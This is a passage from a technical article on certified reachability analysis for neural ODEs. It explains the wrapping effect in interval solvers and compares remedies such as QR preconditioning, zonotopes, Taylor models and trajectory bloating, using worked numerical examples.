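For the actual network, with tanh in place of a straight line, look at the right-hand edge of a square of half-width r around the origin. During a very short step, the new edge depends on how fast states on the old edge move outwards. Since x₁′ = −tanh(x₂), the fastest is at x₂ = −r, where the speed is tanh(r). By symmetry the other three edges move out at the same speed, so in the limit of short steps

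r′ = tanh(r)

The derivative of sinh(r) along this path is cosh(r)·tanh(r), which equals sinh(r). Hence sinh(r) grows exactly like e^t:

sinh r(t) = sinh(0.1)·e^t

At time 0.1 this gives a half-width of 0.1105, which is consistent with the one-step results for short Euler steps. The half-width grows to 1.58 after half a turn and to about 4.68 after a full turn, at t = 2π, while the true maximum is 0.142.

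The bound becomes useless long before that. In the earlier safety task, where states with x₁ ≥ 0.15 are unsafe, the proof fails at time 0.41, when the box reaches x₁ = 0.15. By then the network has rotated the states by less than a tenth of a turn.

The figure of 4.68 doesn't depend on a particular solver. In *Wrapping Effect and Wrapping Function*, Anguelov and Markov (1998) proved that methods of the type Anguelov's thesis calls "propagate and wrap", which carry the box forward and then enclose the result in a new box, all converge to the same limit. They call this limit the wrapping function. In the thesis, Anguelov measures the wrapping effect by the difference between this limit and the tightest box around the true set. More accurate arithmetic and higher-order formulas bring such a method closer to 4.68 as its steps shrink, but they cannot move that limit closer to the true value.

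A purely linear rotation would have widened the box to 53.5 in the same time. The network does better because tanh never exceeds 1. By time 3.6 the half-width is 2 and the edges move at 96% of the maximum speed. From then on growth is practically linear:

r(t) ≈ t − 1.61

After two full turns the box has a half-width of 10.96, whereas exponential growth would have given almost 29,000. Even with linear growth, the enclosure isn't informative, because |tanh| < 1 already implies that no coordinate exceeds 0.1 + t, and from the first turn on the computed bound is only 1.71 lower.

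A leak term changes the final stage again. Consider

x₁′ = −x₁ − 2tanh(x₂)
x₂′ = −x₂ + 2tanh(x₁)

Near the origin this system behaves like the linear one with matrix A above, so trajectories from the small starting box spiral into the origin. The square box follows r′ = −r + 2tanh(r), so it grows at first and then settles at 1.915, where the two terms cancel. From then on the solver reports a constant, finite bound, and a user can't tell from the output that the true states are nearly zero.

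### How a wide box leads to blow-up

For a nonlinear network, a wider box can also make the bounds grow faster. The mean-value form of the Taylor step, which Nedialkov and Jackson use, multiplies distances from the centre of the box by a matrix built from Jacobians over the whole box. The solver must allow for the steepest slope anywhere in the box when it computes the next width, and a wider box can include steeper slopes.

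A saturated neuron shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose its input is 3 along the true trajectory. The slope of tanh there is 0.0099, so the neuron passes on almost no uncertainty. If the input interval around 3 has a half-width of 0.5, the largest slope in it is 0.027. With a half-width of 2, the largest slope is 0.42. With a half-width of 3, the interval includes zero, where the slope is 1, so the solver's bounds must allow for a sensitivity a hundred times the true one.

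In the two-neuron example, the slope is already close to 1 at the start, and the Jacobian form fails in another way. Its upper bound on the slope stays at 1 however wide the box becomes, so the solver never benefits from saturation. The half-width follows r′ = r and reaches 53.5 after a full turn, compared with 4.68 when the solver evaluates the network directly. The Jacobian form tightened a single step on a small box, but it is the worse choice once the box is large.

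Since the slope of tanh can't exceed 1, the feedback stops at some point, and the bounds for a tanh network grow at most exponentially. With other functions they can become infinite in finite time. Replace tanh in the example by the cube, so that x₁′ = −x₂³ and x₂′ = x₁³. The quantity x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ is now constant, and no coordinate ever exceeds 0.119. The box follows r′ = r³, so

r(t) = 0.1/√(1 − 0.02t)

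The half-width is 0.22 at time 40 and 0.71 at time 49. At time 50 it is infinite.

A real solver stops before that. With the cube, the test for the rough box can succeed only if the step is at most 0.148/r², where r is the box's half-width. At a half-width of 0.1, steps can be almost 15 time units long, but at 10 they can be no longer than 0.0015. The steps shrink towards zero as the box grows, and the solver never gets past time 50. Neher and colleagues write that validated solvers in general give far too pessimistic bounds on some problems and break down on others. Models of machines under neural control often contain products of states, whose slopes have no upper limit, so breakdown is a practical risk even if the controller uses tanh.

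### Wrapping as an instability of the method

Researchers first treated wrapping as the geometric problem of finding a shape that encloses the solution set with little excess space. Nedialkov and Jackson, in *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, treated it as a problem of numerical stability. An ordinary solver is unstable if it magnifies small errors from step to step even though the true solutions don't. In their view, an interval method that wraps is unstable in the same sense, so reducing wrapping means finding a more stable way to advance the solution.

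For a linear system, an ordinary solver multiplies its error by a matrix T at each step, while a solver that re-boxes multiplies the half-widths of its box by |T|, so stability again depends on the spectral radii of T and |T|.

For Euler's method on the matrix A from before, T = I + hA, and the ordinary method is stable for steps shorter than 0.4. Each row of |T| sums to |1 − h| + 2h, which is greater than 1 for every positive h, so the interval version is unstable at every step size, even without the remainder.

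A short enough step removes the instability that the remainder causes on a decaying system with one coordinate, but wrapping can persist or get worse as the step shrinks. Automatic step-size control based only on the truncation error therefore can't correct wrapping.

The stability view is useful in practice because eigenvalues are easier to analyse than the shapes of successive sets. Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016) later used it to compare two remedies and found that for both, the overestimation on linear problems depends on the spectral radius of a particular matrix. The analysis is less complete for trained networks, because their Jacobian changes along the trajectory and no single matrix determines whether the bounds grow.

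### The same effect in the layers of ordinary networks

An ordinary network also applies one map after another, and the simplest way to certify it, interval bound propagation, computes a new box after every layer. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) proves an approximate growth law for this method on k linear layers with n neurons each. Every weight matrix is a randomly chosen orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any distance. The inputs fill a box of half-width 1.

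Each row of such a matrix is a random vector of length 1. The absolute values of its entries add up to about √(2n/π), and for large n the sum varies little around this value. One layer therefore multiplies the half-widths by √(2n/π), and k layers give

(√(2n/π))ᵏ

The composition of all k layers is also an orthogonal map, so the tightest box has a half-width of only about √(2n/π) at any depth. For five layers of 100 neurons, the computed half-width is about 32,000, while that of the tightest box is about 8.

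The formula assumes no activation functions and is accurate only for wide layers. For n = 2 it gives a factor of 1.13, while the average of |cos h| + |sin h| over all angles is 1.27. Krukowski and colleagues defend orthogonal matrices as a natural way to initialise a deep network, but training changes the weights. A ReLU activation would roughly halve the width of an interval around zero by cutting off its negative half. The factor for 100 neurons would then be closer to 4 than to 8, but the growth would still be exponential. Tanh layers would keep the intervals within [−1, 1], but a bound that fills this range is equally useless.

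Each layer in the theorem is a large rotation, whereas a time step of a neural ODE changes the state only slightly, so the theorem doesn't carry over simply by counting time steps as layers. If a solver divides a fixed horizon into more and more steps, the growth approaches a finite limit, such as 535 for the rotating square. For a neural ODE, exponential growth comes from lengthening the horizon.

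The dependence on width does carry over, at least as a rough estimate. Take a linear system with 100 coordinates in which A is antisymmetric, so the flow is a pure rotation, and let the entries in each row be random with squares that add up to 1. Their absolute values add up to about 8, so the box grows roughly like e^(8t), by a factor of about 2,900 in one time unit. The true set only rotates, so no coordinate can exceed ten times the starting half-width.

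## Choosing a set shape that rotates and stretches with the solutions

A solver can reduce wrapping by storing the set in a shape that turns with the flow. When the user wants bounds on the coordinates, the solver still draws a box around that shape. The next step starts from the tilted shape, so the box's extra space doesn't accumulate.

### Boxes in moving coordinates

Let c be the centre of the set, and let the columns of a matrix A, the frame, give the directions of its edges. The set consists of the points

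c + Ay, with |yᵢ| ≤ rᵢ for every i

If A is the identity, this is an ordinary box. Suppose that one time step multiplies every state by a matrix T and adds an error from a small box with centre s and half-widths z, which covers truncation and rounding. The centre moves to Tc + s. The obvious choice for the new frame is TA, because the flow carries the old edges exactly there. Only the error box then has to be fitted into the new frame:

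A → TA, r → r + |(TA)⁻¹|z

Neher and colleagues call this the parallelepiped method. For a linear system it removes all wrapping of the starting set, but the inverse matrix can magnify small errors until the bounds are useless. Suppose the system leaves one direction unchanged and shrinks another like e^(−t), and the set's edges start at 45° to both. By time 10 the edges are less than 0.0001 radians from parallel, and the inverse has entries of about 15,600. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the shrinking direction then adds 0.016 to the half-widths r. At time 20 an error of the same size adds more than 300.

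Lohner's method keeps the edges perpendicular. It uses the QR factorisation TA = QR, in which the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and R has zeros below its diagonal. The first column of Q points along the first edge, the second along the part of the second edge that is perpendicular to the first, and so on. The solver takes Q as the new frame and encloses the parallelepiped in a box with these edges:

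A → Q, r → |QᵀTA|r + |Qᵀ|z

The inverse of Q is its transpose Qᵀ, so the entries of Qᵀ never exceed 1 in absolute value, and an n-dimensional error box with equal sides widens by at most a factor of √n when it is converted to the frame's coordinates.

When each step rotates the square by an eighth of a turn, the columns of T are (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). They are already perpendicular, so Q = T, QᵀTA is the identity, and the half-widths do not change. After eight steps the frame is back at its starting position and the square still has width 0.1, whereas re-boxing at every step had widened it to 1.6. The width stays the same for any step length, and errors add up from step to step instead of multiplying.

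Wrapping returns when the flow shears the set. For example, the matrix T with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) maps a square of half-width 1 to a parallelogram of area 4 with edge directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). The enclosing rectangle has area 8 if the factorisation starts from the shorter edge and 6 if it starts from the longer one. Lohner therefore sorts the edges by decreasing length before each factorisation.

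A nonlinear network adds another source of growth. Its slopes vary over the set, so the solver can compute only an interval for each entry of T. It rotates the frame using the midpoints of these intervals and adds the deviations to the half-widths. In the two-neuron example, the slopes of tanh lie roughly between 0.98 and 1. With very short steps, the half-width in the moving frame grows from 0.1 to 0.110 during a full turn, and the bound on each coordinate never exceeds 0.154. The true maximum is 0.1415, and the bound from boxes was 4.68.

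With steps of 0.1 and a second-order Taylor formula, the truncation errors of all 63 steps together add only about 0.002 more. Each step takes a few products and factorisations of n × n matrices, on the order of n³ operations.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments. It contains the points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₘgₘ, with every βⱼ between −1 and 1

The vectors gⱼ are the generators. A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis, and a parallelepiped in n dimensions has n generators that can point in any direction. A zonotope can have more generators than dimensions, so extra generators can represent errors without fitting them into an existing frame.

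A linear map T sends a zonotope's centre c to Tc and each generator gⱼ to Tgⱼ, which gives the exact image of the set. To add an error box, the solver appends one generator per axis. In coordinate i, the tightest box around the zonotope has a half-width equal to the sum of the absolute values of the generators' i-th entries.

In the two-neuron example, the starting box has generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). After an eighth of a turn, they are close to (0.0707, 0.0707) and (−0.0707, 0.0707), and their absolute values sum to 0.1414 in each coordinate.

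The solver can replace tanh with a straight line and an error interval. For |x| ≤ 0.1415, tanh(x) lies within 0.00024 of 0.995x. The interval of slopes in Lohner's method allows a deviation of up to 0.0014 over the same range, about six times as much. With the line, very short steps and all generators kept, the bound on each coordinate stays below 0.144 up to time 7, which proves the earlier safety property that x₁ never reaches 0.15. Lohner's method with slope intervals would fail to prove it during the last quarter of the turn. The gain comes from the treatment of tanh, and a solver could use the same line in a moving frame.

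However, each step adds n generators, so 63 steps in the plane turn 2 generators into 128. With 100 coordinates, 1,000 steps would produce about 100,000 generators with 100 entries each. The solver therefore has to reduce their number from time to time by replacing a group of generators with the box around them. This replacement, called order reduction, reintroduces wrapping.

How much of the wrapping effect returns depends on which generators the solver merges. Merging all of them at every step is the same as re-boxing. Suppose instead that the solver always keeps the two generators of the starting box and merges the rest eight times per turn. With an error of 0.00002 per step of 0.1, each eighth of a turn adds about 0.0002 of new error. But the mergers also multiply the accumulated error by about 16 per turn, as re-boxing did for the rotating square. The error is 0.007 after one turn but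 about 0.12 after two, which is more than the half-width of the starting box. Merging only the shortest generators avoids much of this growth, because the accumulated error then keeps its tilted form.

Zonotopes are also convex and symmetric about their centre. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses polynomial zonotopes, in which products and powers of shared factors may multiply the generators. For example, the points α(1, 0) + α²(0, 1) with α between −1 and 1 form exactly the arc of y = x² that no convex set could fit in the earlier example. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are also polynomial zonotopes, but the number of terms keeps growing, so they too require order reduction.

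### Taylor models

A Taylor model writes each coordinate at the current time as a polynomial in the starting state plus a remainder interval. If (a, b) is the starting state of the two-neuron network, then

xᵢ ∈ pᵢ(a, b) + Iᵢ

Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino popularized the technique for differential equations. Mathematicians had invented it around 1980 and used early versions in computer-assisted proofs, according to *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002).

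To compute the polynomial, the solver applies the Picard operator to polynomials instead of boxes. It starts from the constant path (a, b) and replaces tanh(x) by x − x³/3. The first application gives

x₁ = a − tb + tb³/3

and two more applications give, at t = 0.1,

x₁ ≈ 0.995a − 0.0998b + 0.033b³

plus smaller terms. The solver then guesses an interval for everything it has left out and checks that the Picard operator maps the polynomial plus interval into itself. This is the same kind of test as for the rough box.

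The term in b³ lets the edges of the set bend. In the two-neuron network, the corners of the starting box rotate more slowly than states near the centre, falling about 1.8° behind per turn, so the square twists. A Taylor model can represent this twisted shape, but a parallelepiped can only enclose it because its edges are straight.

The advantage grows with the nonlinearity. Neher and colleagues tested the system u′ = v, v′ = u², started from a square of width 0.1, with Lohner's program AWA and with Berz and Makino's COSY Infinity. Both programs used expansions of order 18 and the QR method. AWA's enclosures grew very rapidly and it stopped at time 3.75, while COSY Infinity continued to time 6.

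The remainder interval is still a box, and the simplest version of the method encloses it in a new box at every step. If the solutions rotate and the steps are short, the remainder therefore grows by a factor of up to 535 per turn. A remainder of 10⁻⁹ can grow to about 0.15 after three turns, even if the polynomial part is exact. Berz and Makino developed two remedies.

Shrink wrapping removes the remainder by enlarging the polynomial part until it covers the remainder. In one dimension, x + [−δ, δ] with x in [−1, 1] becomes (1 + δ)x, which has the same range but no separate interval. If the solver then squares the expression with δ = 0.1, ordinary Taylor model multiplication of the first form gives [−0.21, 1.21], while the square of the second, 1.1x, lies in [0, 1.21]. For a linear system, shrink wrapping acts like the parallelepiped method, and it fails when the parallelepiped's edges become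 nearly parallel.

Preconditioning instead applies Lohner's idea to Taylor models. The solver represents the set as a composition of two Taylor models. The inner one maps the starting state to coordinates in the current frame, and the outer one maps these coordinates to the actual state. The solver propagates only the outer model through the differential equation. At the end of each step, it computes a QR factorisation of the outer model's linear part, keeps Q as the new frame, and moves everything else, including the remainder, into the inner model. It then rescales the frame coordinates to fill [−1, 1]. Without this scaling, the outer model might not contain the whole set, and the bound could be unsound.

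Neher and colleagues compared the methods on three linear systems, each with three coordinates and a starting cube of width 0.002. The entries give the width of the bound on the first coordinate at time 100, or the time at which the program stopped.

| Method | Rotation | Contraction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New box at every step | stopped at 76.5 | 0.0017 | stopped at 85.5 |
| Parallelepiped | 0.0030 | stopped at 52.6 | stopped at 75.2 |
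| Lohner's QR | 0.0030 | 0.0017 | 0.0027 |
| Taylor model, remainder as a box | 1.6 × 10³⁷ | 7.4 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Taylor model, shrink wrapping | 0.0030 | 3.0 × 10¹¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| Taylor model, QR | 0.0030 | 0.0017 | 0.0027 |

Only the two QR methods work on all three systems. On these linear problems, the polynomials do not make the bounds narrower, and on the rotation the Taylor model program took 3,546 steps while AWA took 449. The authors could not explain why the untreated Taylor model fails on the contraction, where plain boxes succeed.

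Dimension is the main limit on Taylor models. Neumaier notes that a polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients. At degree 4, that is 15 for two variables and 1,001 for ten. Even at degree 2, a state with 784 coordinates would need about 308,000 coefficients per coordinate, or 242 million in total. Neumaier also warns that on wide enough boxes a Taylor form usually overestimates a great deal and may be worse than plain interval arithmetic.

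### The error in shrink wrapping and its correction

Makino and Berz published a theorem that gives the factor for shrink wrapping. The solver first removes the constant part of the polynomial and multiplies by the inverse of its linear part, so that the map is close to the identity. Write the result as M(x) = x + S(x), for x in the cube B = [−1, 1]ⁿ. If S never exceeds s, its partial derivatives never exceed t, and the remainder lies in [−d, d] in each coordinate, the theorem multiplies the output M(x) by

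q = 1 + d/((1 − (n − 1)t)(1 − s))

The enlarged set was supposed to contain the old set plus the remainder. Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, showed by counterexample that it need not. Let

M(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + 0.24x₁² − 0.99), d = 0.0052

Here s = 0.99 and t = 0.48, so the formula gives q = 2. The corner (1, 1) maps to (1, 0.25). After doubling, a point with first coordinate 1 must come from x₁ = 0.5, and its second coordinate is then at most 2 × (1 + 0.06 − 0.99) = 0.14. The enlarged set therefore does not contain (1, 0.25), which is in the original set, even before the remainder is added.

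The published proof assumed that multiplying the set by q > 1 moves its border outwards in every coordinate direction. This is true of a box around the origin, but a general set stretches radially, so a slanted edge can move inwards along one of the axes.

This example has a large constant term, which the normalisation would have removed. Bünger's other counterexample has no constant or linear terms in S:

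M(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + α(x₁² − x₂²))

The counterexample works for every α between 0 and 1/4 and every positive d up to 1/20, so the theorem fails even if the nonlinear part is required to be small. With α = 0.1 and d = 0.005, the formula gives q ≈ 1.0069. The point (0.995, 1.005) belongs to the old set plus the remainder, but when the first coordinate is 0.995, the second coordinate in the new set reaches only 1.0046. This gap of 0.0004 would be invisible in a plot, but it means the enclosure is no longer guaranteed.

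Bünger's correction stretches the domain instead of the output, replacing M(x) by M(qx). In its simplest form, with t bounding the partial derivatives of S over the stretched cube qB and nt < 1, the factor is

q = 1 + d/(1 − nt)

To see why this works, take any x̂ in B and any error v of size at most d in each coordinate. The proof must find a point x in qB with M(x) = M(x̂) + v. Rearranged, this says that x is a fixed point of

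h(x) = M(x̂) + v − S(x)

The cube of half-width q − 1 around x̂ lies inside qB. On this cube, S(x) differs from S(x̂) by at most nt(q − 1), so h(x) differs from x̂ by at most nt(q − 1) + d, which equals q − 1 by the choice of q. Therefore h maps the cube into itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it has a fixed point there, which is the required x.

Bünger also gives a version with a separate factor for each coordinate. In the first counterexample, where the old formula doubled the set and still missed a point, the derivatives are too large for the simple version to apply. The refined version does apply, and it needs to stretch the domain by factors of only about 1.0052 and 1.0077.

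The flaw affects solvers that rely on the old theorem. Bünger names COSY Infinity, where Makino and Berz implemented the method, and RIOT, which always uses the method and so may return incorrect bounds. He doesn't show that any published enclosure was wrong. The error doesn't affect the linear tests in the table, because stretching a linear map's input gives the same set as stretching its output.

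The corrected method remains competitive. Bünger's solver verifyode enclosed the orbit of asteroid 1997 XF11 over 5.5 years with a width of 0.00012 in the first coordinate, compared with 0.00015 for COSY Infinity with QR preconditioning and 0.00089 for AWA. But verifyode, which has no preconditioning, stopped after about 7.6 years, while COSY Infinity with QR continued to 23 years. AWA took about five seconds to cover the 5.5 years, while the Taylor model solvers took between one and 31 hours, although Bünger ran verifyode on a different computer from the others.

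### Linear and nonlinear neural ODE layers in NNVODE

These methods all apply to a neural ODE once the solver can bound the network f and its derivatives. NNVODE, a tool by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, processes a model's layers in order and selects a set shape based on whether each layer is an ordinary layer or a neural ODE.

NNVODE uses star sets for ordinary layers. Like a zonotope, a star set has a centre and generators, but its coefficients can be restricted by any linear inequalities, not just limited to [−1, 1]. This suits ReLU layers, because each neuron divides its input into a negative and a positive part, and a linear inequality describes either part exactly. NNVODE can therefore compute the exact output set of a ReLU layer, though this splits one star into many, or it can enclose the output in a single larger star. For tanh and sigmoid layers, it offers only the enclosure.

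If a neural ODE layer is linear, x′ = Ax + b, NNVODE keeps using star sets. The flow over time t multiplies all differences between states by the matrix e^(At), so the centre follows its own trajectory, the generators rotate and stretch, and the inequalities on their coefficients stay the same. NNVODE therefore does not need to re-enclose the set, and no wrapping occurs.

For a nonlinear layer, NNVODE passes the set to CORA, a reachability toolbox that works with zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes. The user can fix the step size and other settings or let CORA adapt them. Because CORA uses zonotopes, the analysis of nonlinear layers has all their limits, including the need for order reduction. Converting the set can also lose accuracy, because a star with general inequalities is usually not a zonotope and has to be enclosed in a larger set. In a model with several neural ODE layers, this can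 happen before each of them.

### Linear Taylor models with affine bounds on the network

Full Taylor models have too many coefficients for large states, and evaluating a network term by term loosens their remainders. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* reduces both problems in a tool called DiffReach. It restricts the polynomial to its linear part:

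x ∈ c + Az + I

Here z contains the n coordinates of the set at the start of the step and the time within the step. The matrix A has n(n + 1) entries, which is 5,256 for a state with 72 coordinates. An optional term, the product of time and z, captures some of the curvature. Because the arrays always have the same size, a graphics processor can handle many sets in parallel.

DiffReach bounds the network using CROWN, a method that bounds an ordinary network's output between two affine functions of its input. CROWN works backwards from the output and chooses each layer's bounds based on the layers after it. DiffReach requires the lower and upper bounds to have the same slopes, so they differ only by a constant and the result is again a linear Taylor model.

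CROWN normally takes a box as input, and enclosing the set in a box would discard its tilt. DiffReach therefore adds the map c + Az + r as a layer in front of the network. The new inputs, z and the remainder r, range over boxes, and the added layer represents the tilt.

The slopes tighten the bound in the earlier example tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂), where interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 0.3948 instead of 0.1993. Over inputs in [−0.2, 0.2], tanh(x) lies within 0.00066 of the line 0.990x. If we use this line to bound both neurons, the x₂ terms cancel and the upper bound falls to about 0.1994.

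DiffReach uses these affine bounds in the Picard steps whenever the rate of change is a network, so the method covers continuous-time neural dynamics. Wrapping still occurs through I, which absorbs all curvature that the linear part cannot express. In a test on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a neural controller, the median enclosure had 1.86 times the volume of a region estimated by sampling. Over a horizon five times as long, the ratio was 18.6, equivalent to about 28% extra width in each dimension. This figure excludes runs with infinite enclosures, which made up 42% of all runs at the longer horizon. The quadrotor's own equations were analytical, so the test provides little evidence of how quickly the bounds grow when the dynamics themselves are a trained network.

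### Chebyshev polynomial zonotopes

An enclosure needs a polynomial that is accurate over a whole interval, but a Taylor polynomial is most accurate at its centre. For tanh, the Taylor series around 0 converges only for |x| < π/2, or about 1.57, because tanh becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±iπ/2. On a wider interval, raising the degree eventually makes the enclosure worse.

Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev interpolant, which matches the function at selected points across the interval. Each additional degree shrinks the interpolant's error by a roughly constant factor on an interval of any width, although wider intervals need higher degrees for the same accuracy. For the sigmoid function on [−4, 4], raising the degree from 8 to 32 increases the Taylor error from 2.1 to 700 but reduces the Chebyshev error from 0.0018 to 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

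The difference between Taylor polynomials and Chebyshev interpolants is modest on narrow sets. In the two-neuron example, the inputs to tanh stay far below 1.57. The Chebyshev interpolant of degree 2 has no quadratic term and is the line 0.995x from the zonotope calculation. Its error is 0.00024, compared with 0.00094 for the Taylor polynomial of the same degree, which is x.

The method does not yet certify continuous-time networks. Xie and Alanwar's guarantees apply to a discrete map from one state to the next. For a differential equation, this map is one step of the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, and the guarantees do not cover the difference between that step and the true flow. They explain that a continuous-time version would need a validated bound on this difference at every step and an enclosure of the solutions between steps. Existing validated Runge–Kutta methods provide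 both. Xie and Alanwar left out the bound and the enclosure because these would be the same for the Taylor and Chebyshev versions they compare.

If a neural ODE always runs with this solver and step size, the discrete guarantee may be the relevant one, since it covers the calculation the computer performs, apart from rounding. It does not apply to other step sizes or to adaptive solvers.

### Which shape to choose

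The dimensions in this table are rough guides, based on storage requirements and the sizes of the tests above. "Narrow" means each activation function is nearly straight over the set.

| Dimension | Nonlinearity | Horizon | Reasonable first choice | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to hundreds | Linear layer | Long | Star sets or zonotopes moved by e^(At) | Generators, if errors are added at each step |
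| Up to tens | Mild, narrow set | Long | Lohner's QR method | Shear and varying slopes |
| Up to about ten | Strong, set bends | Long | Taylor models with QR preconditioning | Number of coefficients |
| Tens | Moderate | Medium | Zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes | Order reduction |
| Up to about 100 | Network dynamics, narrow set | Short | Linear Taylor models with affine network bounds | Growth of the remainder |
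| Small | Wide set across tanh or sigmoid | Fixed number of solver steps | Chebyshev polynomial zonotopes | No continuous-time guarantee yet |

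## Bloating one trajectory into a ball or ellipsoid

A solver can also follow a single trajectory, usually the one from the centre of the starting set, and draw a ball around it large enough to contain all the others. This is usually called bloating. A single point has no shape that could fit badly, so the difficulty is finding a radius that is guaranteed to be large enough but is still small. The tool C2E2 computes the radius from the Jacobian of the differential equation, while LRT and its successor LRT-NG compute it from the derivative of the flow.

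### From the derivative of the flow to a radius

The deformation gradient F(t, x) is the derivative of the flow Φ(t, x) with respect to the starting state x. Column j of this matrix describes how the state at time t shifts when the j-th coordinate of the starting state shifts slightly. At time 0 nothing has moved yet, so F is the identity. To find how F changes, swap the order of the two derivatives and apply the chain rule:

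F′ = ∂/∂x (∂Φ/∂t) = ∂/∂x f(Φ) = J(Φ)·F, with F(0) = I

Here J = ∂f/∂x is the Jacobian. A solver can integrate this equation together with the trajectory. For a linear system x′ = Ax, F equals e^(At) for every starting state. For a nonlinear network, J depends on the state, so F varies with the starting state.

Now take a starting ball with centre c and radius δ₀, and any state x in it. The straight segment from c to x lies inside the ball, and integrating F along it gives

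Φ(t, x) − Φ(t, c) = (∫₀¹ F(t, c + s(x − c)) ds)·(x − c)

The norm ‖F‖ is the largest factor by which F lengthens any vector. If ‖F‖ is at most Λ at every state in the starting ball, the average in the large brackets also has norm at most Λ. The two trajectories are then at most Λ‖x − c‖ apart. This is the mean value inequality, and it gives

radius(t) = Λ(t)·δ₀

Λ is the stretching factor. A solver can't evaluate F at infinitely many starting states, so it computes an interval matrix that contains F for all of them and bounds the norm of every matrix in it.

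Cyranka, Islam and colleagues (2017) built the tool LRT on this argument in *Lagrangian Reachability*. The term "Lagrangian" comes from continuum mechanics, where engineers describe a deforming body by following its material points. Here the body is the starting ball, and the flow deforms it.

In the two-neuron example, the smallest ball around the starting box has radius 0.1414, and its centre stays at the origin because f is zero there. States further out rotate more slowly, so after a full turn F is the identity plus a small shear. The norm of F is largest at the edge of the disc, where it is about 1.032. If F were known exactly, the ball after a full turn would have radius 0.146, while the true maximum of each coordinate is 0.1415.

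### A cheaper bound from the Jacobian

Computing F for a state with n coordinates means integrating n² extra equations. The logarithmic norm avoids this. Over a very short time h, F is close to I + hJ, so lengths grow at a relative rate of at most

μ(J) = limit of (‖I + hJ‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero

Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii introduced this quantity independently in the late 1950s, according to *Contraction analysis of switched systems* (2011). For Euclidean distance, it is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2, the formula used earlier to separate real growth from wrapping.

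Suppose μ(J) is at most b throughout a convex region that contains two trajectories. Let y be the difference between them and J̄ the average Jacobian on the segment that joins them. Then y′ = J̄y, and

d/dt ‖y‖² = yᵀ(J̄ + J̄ᵀ)y ≤ 2b‖y‖²

so the distance grows at most like e^(bt). The Lipschitz constant L gives a similar bound, e^(Lt), but L can never be negative, whereas b can. As Mitra points out in lecture slides, b is also usually much smaller than L.

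The two-neuron network has L = 1, so the Lipschitz bound lets the disc grow 535-fold in a full turn, to a radius of 76. For the logarithmic norm, only the off-diagonal entry of (J + Jᵀ)/2 matters, as before. Since the slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², this entry is

(tanh²(x₂) − tanh²(x₁))/2

The largest eigenvalue is the absolute value of this entry. In a disc of radius R it is at most tanh²(R)/2, which is less than R²/2. The radius therefore satisfies

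R′ ≤ R³/2, and hence R(t) ≤ R₀/√(1 − R₀²t)

With R₀² = 0.02, the disc's radius grows from 0.1414 to 0.1512 by t = 2π, while boxes carried forward in very short steps reached 4.68. The disc grows less because the network rotates the states and a disc looks the same after any rotation. In the earlier safety task, where states with x₁ ≥ 0.15 are unsafe, we can prove safety until about t = 5.6 with the disc, compared with 0.41 with the boxes.

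That still falls short of the horizon of 7. The bound b covers the distance between any two trajectories in the disc, but bloating needs only the distance to one known trajectory. *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (2024) uses this difference by replacing the interval Jacobian with a "mixed" Jacobian that relates each state to the known trajectory.

A similar hand calculation works for the two-neuron network. The centre stays at the origin, so the average slope of tanh between 0 and x, tanh(x)/x, can replace the slope at x. The average lies between 1 − R²/3 and 1, while the slope itself can fall to about 1 − R². The inequality improves to R′ ≤ R³/6, and the radius is then 0.1445 after a full turn and 0.1448 at time 7, which proves the safety property.

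A leak term can make the bound shrink. For the earlier leaky network, whose square box settled at 1.915, the logarithmic norm gives R′ ≤ −R + R³, and the radius is below 0.001 at time 5.

### Discrepancy functions

Maidens and Arcak (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Using Matrix Measures*, used the logarithmic norm to turn simulated trajectories into guaranteed enclosures and to bound the accumulated simulation error. The user had to supply the bound on μ(J), a step that Fan and Mitra (2015) automated in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*.

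One way to bloat a trajectory is to compute a discrepancy function, which is any function β(x, x′, t) that bounds the distance at time t between the trajectories from x and x′ and goes to zero as x′ approaches x. The second condition lets the user make the enclosures as tight as they like by starting from small enough balls. C2E2 uses discrepancy functions.

Their algorithm needs a simulation that comes with error bounds, so that the trajectory is known to lie in small sets of diameter at most ε. For a time step of length τ that starts with radius Δ, it works as follows:

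1. Take the convex hull of the simulated sets at the two ends of the step and enlarge it by (Δ + ε)e^(Lτ). The result, S, contains every trajectory during the step.
2. Compute J at the centre of S, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2.
3. Bound how far J(x) + J(x)ᵀ can differ in norm from its value at the centre as x ranges over S. Add half of this bound to λ to obtain b.
4. Replace Δ by (Δ + ε)e^(bτ).

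The third step is sound because adding a symmetric matrix E to another symmetric matrix changes each eigenvalue by at most ‖E‖. The steps divide the work in the same way as Moore's two stages.

Using the crude region loosens the bound only slightly in the two-neuron example. With steps of 0.1, the region is about 10% wider than the disc, and the radius after a full turn rises from 0.151 to just under 0.154. *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (2018) takes the same approach for electronic circuits, but starts from an interval matrix that bounds the Jacobian. One of the paper's examples has a rate of −1.05, so the trajectories in that example approach each other.

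### Why the metric matters

A disc suits the two-neuron network because its trajectories are nearly circular. Now consider

x₁′ = −x₂
x₂′ = 4x₁

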